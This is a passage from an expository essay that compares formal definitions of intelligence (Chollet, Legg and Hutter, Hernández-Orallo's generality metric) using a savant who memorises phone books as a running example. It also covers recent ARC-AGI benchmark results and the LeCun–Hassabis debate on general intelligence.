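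Savants score low on Chollet's formula under either explanation of their skills. If they owe their skills to thousands of hours of practice, their experience is very large. If Snyder is right, they start with much of the solution, so their priors are large and they have less left to learn. A savant would score well only by becoming highly skilled with little practice and no special head start, and researchers usually meet savants too late to tell whether this happened.

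### Extending a skill to new material

Researchers can more easily test whether a savant's skill works on material the savant has never seen. Chollet describes a program that stores examples and answers each new question by finding the most similar one. Given enough examples, it can reach almost any level at a video game, but it adapts only to situations close to those it has stored. DB had a similar limit, since he could not name weekdays for dates outside the range of his perpetual calendar. The savants who used the 28-year pattern for future dates could go beyond the dates they had learned.

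Music provides better evidence because a musician can make up something new. In the 1987 experiment that Treffert cites, Hermelin, O'Connor and Sara Lee asked the five savants to continue unfamiliar tunes and invent their own, and found them more inventive than children who had taken lessons. Nobody can continue an unfamiliar tune by imitation alone, so the savants must at least have absorbed how tunes in that style usually go. This counts against Snyder's description of savant skills as "largely imitative".

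An earlier experiment suggests the limits of such knowledge. In 1985, John Sloboda, Hermelin and O'Connor played two unfamiliar piano pieces to NP, a young autistic man, and to a professional pianist. NP reproduced a piece by Grieg almost perfectly after a few hearings, while the professional did far worse. But NP did badly, and the professional did better, on a piece by Bartók that used the whole-tone scale, which lacks the keys and chords of most Western music.

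NP seems to have remembered the Grieg by fitting it to rules of harmony that he already knew. He didn't have a recording in his head, because a recorder would have copied both pieces equally well. Using rules is a more intelligent way to remember music than copying it note by note, but it worked only where those rules applied. A few weeks of listening to Bartók might have been enough for him to get used to the whole-tone scale, and then his poor result would have reflected what he had heard before more than any limit on what he could learn.

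### What becomes of the ancestral goal

Chollet's definition of intelligence does not treat ancestral problems differently from other problems. Learning a directory and learning to find food are both tasks, and evolution matters only through the knowledge the learner is born with. Chollet lists four kinds of knowledge that people seem to have from birth, concerning objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry.

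He gives an example of how much this knowledge helps. People asked to find the shortest route through a small number of points on a page do nearly as well as possible. When asked to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look equally hard in theory, but our ancestors often had reason to find short routes and hardly ever to find long ones.

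Cosmides and Tooby would count a built-in talent for finding short routes as intelligence. Chollet in effect subtracts it, because a learner who starts with the solution gets no credit for reaching it. Similarly, the tick's circuit for responding to butyric acid is intelligent by Cosmides and Tooby's definition, but it scores 0 by Chollet's because the tick already responds correctly and learns nothing.

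The phone-book man's odd goal can still affect his score through the value that the judge gives each task. Chollet calls this value subjective and says that we wouldn't recognize a system as intelligent if it could do nothing that mattered to us. A judge who thinks directories are worthless can set the value of learning them to 0, which removes that task from the scope. Choosing these values is a separate problem for any definition that adds up performance over many tasks.

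### Objections to the definition

One objection is that the definition gives no credit for what a person can already do. A doctor who can't learn new procedures after an illness might still diagnose patients as well as ever, and most people would call her diagnoses intelligent. Chollet can partly account for this, because he treats working out an unfamiliar case as a small piece of learning. But for routine cases, he would have to say that she showed her intelligence earlier, when she was acquiring the skill. Many people use "intelligence" for both learning and performance, so the definition captures only part of the concept by Carnap's test of similarity to ordinary use.

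Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but finds the mathematics unconvincing. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and changing the language can add a constant to every length. Suppose a task's generalization difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1 ÷ 100. In a language that makes every program a million units longer, it becomes 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, or almost 1. Gurevich also points out that no program can calculate these lengths in general, or even approximate them to within a fixed margin.

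Gurevich's change of language would not affect how the two calendar learners compare. Priors and experience are each calculated by subtracting one program length from another, so the extra million cancels out. Both learners' scores would change by the same factor, and the quick learner's score would still be about eight times the other's. But the factor would differ from task to task, so averages over several tasks could change a great deal. Some languages would also lengthen certain programs more than others.

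Gurevich suggests choosing one language carefully and sticking to it, though he thinks the approach doesn't depend on the formula. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich consulted, has a more basic doubt about what real phenomenon the definition describes, given how many things people mean by intelligence. Chollet had partly answered this in 2019 by saying he was offering a useful definition for AI research, not the one true definition. Someone assessing a savant may need a different one.

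### Where the ARC-AGI tests stand

In the same paper, Chollet introduced a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test this kind of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only the knowledge people are born with.

AI systems have now largely mastered the second version. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in this year's competition scored 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles, up from 24 per cent for the previous winner. The third version, launched in March, consists of small games with no instructions. Its scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with the number that first-time human players need, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness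 Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September OpenAI's model was using fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

Scores depend heavily on the testing conditions. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 per cent when it can keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3 per cent under the standard conditions, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 per cent. These scores measure how efficiently a system learns a new game, which is close to what Chollet wanted. But they count only actions within the game, so they leave out everything the system learned in training, which his formula would include under priors or experience. A fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test the ability to come up with new ideas.

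### Lessons for the phone-book man

For judging a person, Chollet's advice on fair comparisons is more useful than his formula. He recommends choosing tasks that everyone can learn, setting a skill level that everyone can reach, and comparing learners who start with similar knowledge. The learner who needs the least experience to reach that level is the most intelligent on those tasks.

A judge could teach the phone-book man a card game, a route across town and a simple code, and count how many attempts he needs to learn each. These tasks should also require little speech and have no time limit, since a slow answer may only mean that he is checking it, as Hughes and colleagues suspected of the savants they studied.

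The code would also show how much his interest in the directory matters. He could learn one code that disguises telephone numbers and an equally difficult one that disguises supermarket prices. If he needed five attempts for the first and fifty for the second, a judge who tested him only on prices would badly underestimate how well he can learn.

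## Adding up performance over many goals

A judge who teaches the phone-book man a card game, a route and a code will have three scores, or four if the directory counts too. The way the judge combines them can decide who comes out ahead. Suppose a specialist and a generalist attempt all four tasks, and a perfect score is 1:

| | Directory | Card game | Route | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
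| Specialist | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The generalist wins if all four tasks count equally. If the directory has a share *w* of the weight, the specialist's total is *w* + 0.2 × (1 − *w*), or 0.2 + 0.8*w*, while the generalist's stays at 0.5. The specialist scores higher when *w* is above 0.375. Two judges who agree on how well each person did at every task will therefore rank them in opposite orders if one gives the directory 35 per cent of the weight and the other gives it 40 per cent.

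A judge might also object to adding the scores, because one high score can then make up for three low ones. Multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root gives the specialist 0.30 and the generalist 0.50. The directory would then need about 57 per cent of the weight to put the specialist ahead. If the judge counts only each person's worst score, the specialist always loses.

### Universal intelligence

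Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a way of weighting tasks that was meant not to depend on anyone's culture or species. They describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
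|---|---|
| π | The agent, represented by its policy |
| μ | An environment, which sets the probability of each observation and reward after anything that has happened so far |
| E | All the environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
| V(μ, π) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
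| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The formula has no symbol for a goal because each environment sets the goal through its rewards. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent, but that would limit each agent to a single goal. Telling the agent what to do would require language, which doesn't work well even with dogs. So, like animal trainers, they reward certain behaviour and leave the agent to work out what earns the reward.

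In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. The coins and the payment rule make up the environment, so a game that paid for wrong guesses would be a different environment with a different goal.

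Which of two agents earns more reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores and then earns 1 in every round. The explorer is far behind after 100 rounds but ahead after 1,000. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward at 1, so they don't need a separate rule for how much early success matters. That depends on how each environment distributes its limited reward over time.

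### Why simpler environments count for more

Any formula of this kind has to give some environments more weight than others, because there are infinitely many of them. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that there is no uniform probability distribution over the whole numbers. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit in an environment's description, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

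Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone taking an intelligence test might have to say what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, followed by 58. We regard 10 as the intelligent answer because it comes from a simpler rule. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to make the same kind of guess, and agents that, on average, prefer the simpler rule score higher under Legg and Hutter's weights.

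*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't obviously follow that success in a simple environment shows more intelligence than success in a complicated one. Complicated environments also aren't always harder. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated one that gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

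### What a specialist scores

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, gets a very small positive score under the formula. Its expected reward in chess is high, but chess is only one fairly complicated environment, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because that program gains a little reward in almost every environment.

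The phone-book man gets even less credit for knowing his directory. Describing a particular list of 100,000 random numbers takes about 2.3 million bits, so an environment that rewards him for reciting it has a weight of about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 2.3 million.

His ability to memorize new directories could raise his score far more than the directory he already knows, which adds almost nothing. Legg and Hutter allow environments to involve chance, so a short program can describe one that generates a random list, shows it to the agent and then rewards correct answers. Someone who could learn any such list would do well there and in many similar environments. Legg and Hutter raise a related objection to an old definition that counted "knowledge possessed" as intelligence. They ask whether a library would then be intelligent, and suggest that information is merely "data" unless someone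 can use it for several purposes.

The formula measures only how much reward an agent gets, so it can't distinguish inability from neglect. If the man ignores a reward for winning at cards because he would rather be memorizing, he scores the same as someone who can't play. Legg and Hutter recognize a related problem in tests on animals, where an animal may fail only because it never learned what the task was.

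Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that nothing could serve every goal, because actions that help with some goals harm others. Legg and Hutter can reply that their agent faces one environment at a time and can learn its goal from the rewards. But before any reward arrives, the agent has to guess, and no guess suits every environment. The weights given to the environments determine which wrong guesses lower its overall score most.

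Those weights can be very sensitive to how we measure the length of a task's description. If we apply Legg and Hutter's rule to the four tasks in the first table, and the directory task takes one bit less to describe than each of the others, it counts twice as much as each of them. It then carries 40 per cent of the total weight, and the specialist wins.

### Dependence on the reference machine

As with Chollet's formula, the program lengths depend on the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter describe this as a choice of *reference machine*, the idealized computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine can change which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter admitted this in 2007, but they expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents.

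Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. Their results concern all the sets of weights that a choice of machine can produce, and several of them involve AIXI. This is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given a particular set of weights. No computer could run it, but it gets the highest possible score if the judge uses the same weights. Leike and Hutter proved that:

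- for any policy a computer could carry out, some machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like;
- whichever machine the judge uses, an AIXI built with a suitably different machine scores as close to the minimum as we like;
- for any AIXI, some machine gives it a score close to 0 while other policies score close to 1;
- if only a fixed number of steps count, some machine gives every policy the same score.

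"Do nothing" is a policy that a computer could carry out, so on some machine it is almost the most intelligent policy there is.

In one of their examples, an agent gets the full reward forever if its first action is to pick up a telephone book, and nothing otherwise. We give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight and share the rest among all the environments in their old proportions. Every environment still counts for something, as the theory requires, but any agent that starts by picking up the book now scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. A judge who can choose the machine therefore has almost as much freedom as one who can invent a goal to fit any behaviour.

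Leike and Hutter claim only that some machines give absurd results. They regard the machines in their main proofs as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to pick out a natural one. One proposal is to allow only machines that a short program can simulate on some standard machine. That would exclude a machine built by their method to favour a man who recites one particular directory, because the machine would have to contain the whole directory. It wouldn't exclude a machine that favours doing nothing, because that policy has a short description. Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine.

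They also prove that a table listing what AIXI would do in every situation can score as close to AIXI as we like, if it covers enough steps. This is a problem for anyone who agrees with Block that a lookup table isn't intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept this sort of consequence because they don't care whether an agent's internal workings look intelligent.

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Schaul and colleagues suggest testing agents on a sample of games and taking computing time into account. They accept that using only games biases the test. Testing the phone-book man on shopping, travel and conversation is also biased, though that may be the right bias for deciding how much help he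 needs.

### Measuring generality separately

In any average, a high score on one goal offsets low scores on others. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by giving each agent two numbers. *Capability* is roughly how difficult a problem the agent can solve, and *generality* is how reliably it solves everything up to that level.

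They begin by plotting ψ(h), the share of problems the agent solves at each difficulty h. The rest follows from that curve:

- Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve.
- M is the area under a second curve, h × ψ(h), which gives more weight to success on hard problems.
- Spread is √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality is 1 ÷ spread.

An agent that solves every problem up to some difficulty, and none harder, has a spread of 0 and infinite generality. If it instead solved some harder problems and failed the same number of easier ones, its capability would stay the same but its generality would fall.

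We can't calculate these numbers from the scores in the first table, because we also need to know which problems each person solved. Suppose that each of the four tasks contains equal numbers of problems at every difficulty from 0 to 10. The same scores could then come about in different ways:

| Person | Problems solved | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady generalist | In every task, everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
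| Patchy generalist | In every task, half the problems at each difficulty | 5 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| Specialist who manages the basics | Every directory problem, and everything up to difficulty 2 in the other tasks | 4 | 3.46 | 0.29 |
| Patchy specialist | Every directory problem, and a fifth of the other problems at each difficulty | 4 | 4.90 | 0.20 |

The specialist who manages the basics solves every problem up to difficulty 2 and a quarter of the harder ones. His capability is 2 + 8 × 0.25 = 4. M is 2 + 0.25 × 48 = 14, so his spread is √(2 × 14 − 4²), or about 3.46.

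Surprisingly, the patchy generalist scores slightly lower on generality than either specialist, even though he does equally well at all four tasks, which is what most people mean by being a generalist. The measure captures how well we can predict a person's successes from the difficulty of the problems. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues chose this approach because a measure of evenness across subjects would depend on how the tester divided up the subjects.

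They also applied the measure to real results. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed the pattern they were built for but failed on easy series that followed a different one. In another test, 496 people attempted mazes, and about 13 per cent failed more often on the easier ones. Capability and generality were almost unrelated in that group, with a correlation of 0.03.

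If the phone-book man can learn 10,000 entries but can't buy a bus ticket, he probably has low generality. But calculating it requires placing both tasks on the same scale of difficulty. If the scale is based on what most people find hard, an autistic man who finds small talk harder than memorizing will look erratic, even if his results follow what is difficult *for him* quite closely. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to measure difficulty from the problem itself, such as by how many things a person has to remember. This works well for comparing two lists, but it is much less clear how many remembered numbers are as difficult as a conversation.

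### Whether any single scale is possible

Chilson and Schwitzgebel largely share Legg and Hutter's view that intelligence involves achieving many goals in many environments, but they think the search for one correct scale is hopeless. To measure intelligence as a single number, someone would have to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, score the agent on each and combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if "Model X" gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible "Model Y" will always give a very different result.

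Even how we divide the tasks can change who scores higher. Suppose we split the directory task into finding a number from a name and finding a name from a number, and the specialist scores 1 on both. With five equally weighted tasks, his average rises to 0.52 while the generalist's stays at 0.50, although neither person's abilities have improved.

Some comparisons are possible without a single scale. If one person does at least as well as another on every task and better on one, that person comes out ahead under any reasonable set of weights. This works only for a limited list of tasks, though. Leike and Hutter proved that over all the environments a computer could simulate, no policy beats another in this way, because there is always an environment that rewards the losing policy for whatever it does differently. When neither person wins on every task, a judge can still report how far the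 result depends on the weights. Reporting that the generalist is ahead unless the directory carries more than 37.5 per cent of the weight is more informative than giving either average.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people at some things and falls below ordinary adults at others. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, had already used "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few areas, including a pocket calculator. Schneider means broader systems, such as chatbots. She warns that anyone who expects AI to become just like a normal adult before it surpasses us may be caught off guard.

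The comparison with human savants is loose, since a human savant doesn't have to be better than other people at anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also note that many autistic people find the concept of savant syndrome deeply problematic. They prefer to call AI "strange intelligence", meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the typical human one. The term describes how much an intelligence resembles ours without ranking it above or below.

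Recent AI results show how hard it can be to describe such a pattern with one number. A model's performance can vary between subjects, and, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games, its score can also depend heavily on the testing conditions. This fits easily with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that ability is relative to an environment as well as a goal. Anyone who wanted a single score would have to decide which testing conditions were fair.

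### Abilities that rise together

The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that abilities often correlate, as they do in the human test scores from which *g* is derived. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found positive correlations among the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, and strong evidence for a general factor. Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found a more mixed result in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks. Three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained the scores better than one.

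The choice of weights matters less when tests correlate strongly. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.6, and two judges each average five different tests, with none in common. Their averages will correlate at (5 × 0.6) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6), or 0.88, so they will rank most systems in a similar order. If the tests correlate at only 0.1, the figure falls to 0.36. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly anticipate this when they say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information *to the extent* that the correlations are weak. For language models on standard tests, Model Y may not differ much from Model X.

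Larger models tend to do better on many tests at once, and Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor rose with size. This doesn't mean that the models have a single ability that would carry over to any task. In Chollet's comparison with sport, people's results on a range of athletic tests would all correlate, and we could call the common factor physical fitness, but being fit wouldn't enable anyone to fly.

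A correlation also depends on who is in the sample. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that adding many copies of an odd AI specialist to a group can change which agents look exceptional. The two numbers they calculate for each agent would stay the same, provided that the difficulty scale wasn't based on the group's results. Correlations give us reason to expect certain abilities in a savant before anyone has tested him, but once he has been tested, his scores are better evidence.

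### Whether people are generalists

The phone-book man looks narrow partly because we assume that other people are general. The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that they are. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he called human intelligence "actually quite specialized". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that he later said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS" and that our own generality was an illusion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

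LeCun supported his claim with a calculation based on the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre can be on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and so 2^(2^1,000,000) possible visual tasks that give each signal a yes or a no. A brain with 100 trillion connections, each described by 32 bits, could be set up in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways, so it could perform only a vanishingly small fraction of those tasks.

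Hassabis thought LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

Much of this disagreement is about how much weight each task should get. LeCun's calculation counts every possible task equally, and nearly all of those tasks are patternless lists of yeses and noes, with one answer for every possible image. Legg and Hutter's formula gives any one such list almost no weight, so being unable to learn it hardly affects a person's score. Even so, they doubted that people would do especially well, because much of the brain deals with information from the human senses. They wondered whether some learning programs might score about as high.

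LeCun has since co-written a paper that proposes replacing the goal of artificial general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", The Decoder reports. The new name doesn't settle which tasks should count. If every possible task counts equally, the phone-book man and a neighbour who can cook, drive and tell a good story are both extreme specialists, and the difference between them is too small to measure. The difference becomes large if we count only tasks that people need or enjoy, and cooking fits that description much better than memorizing a directory.
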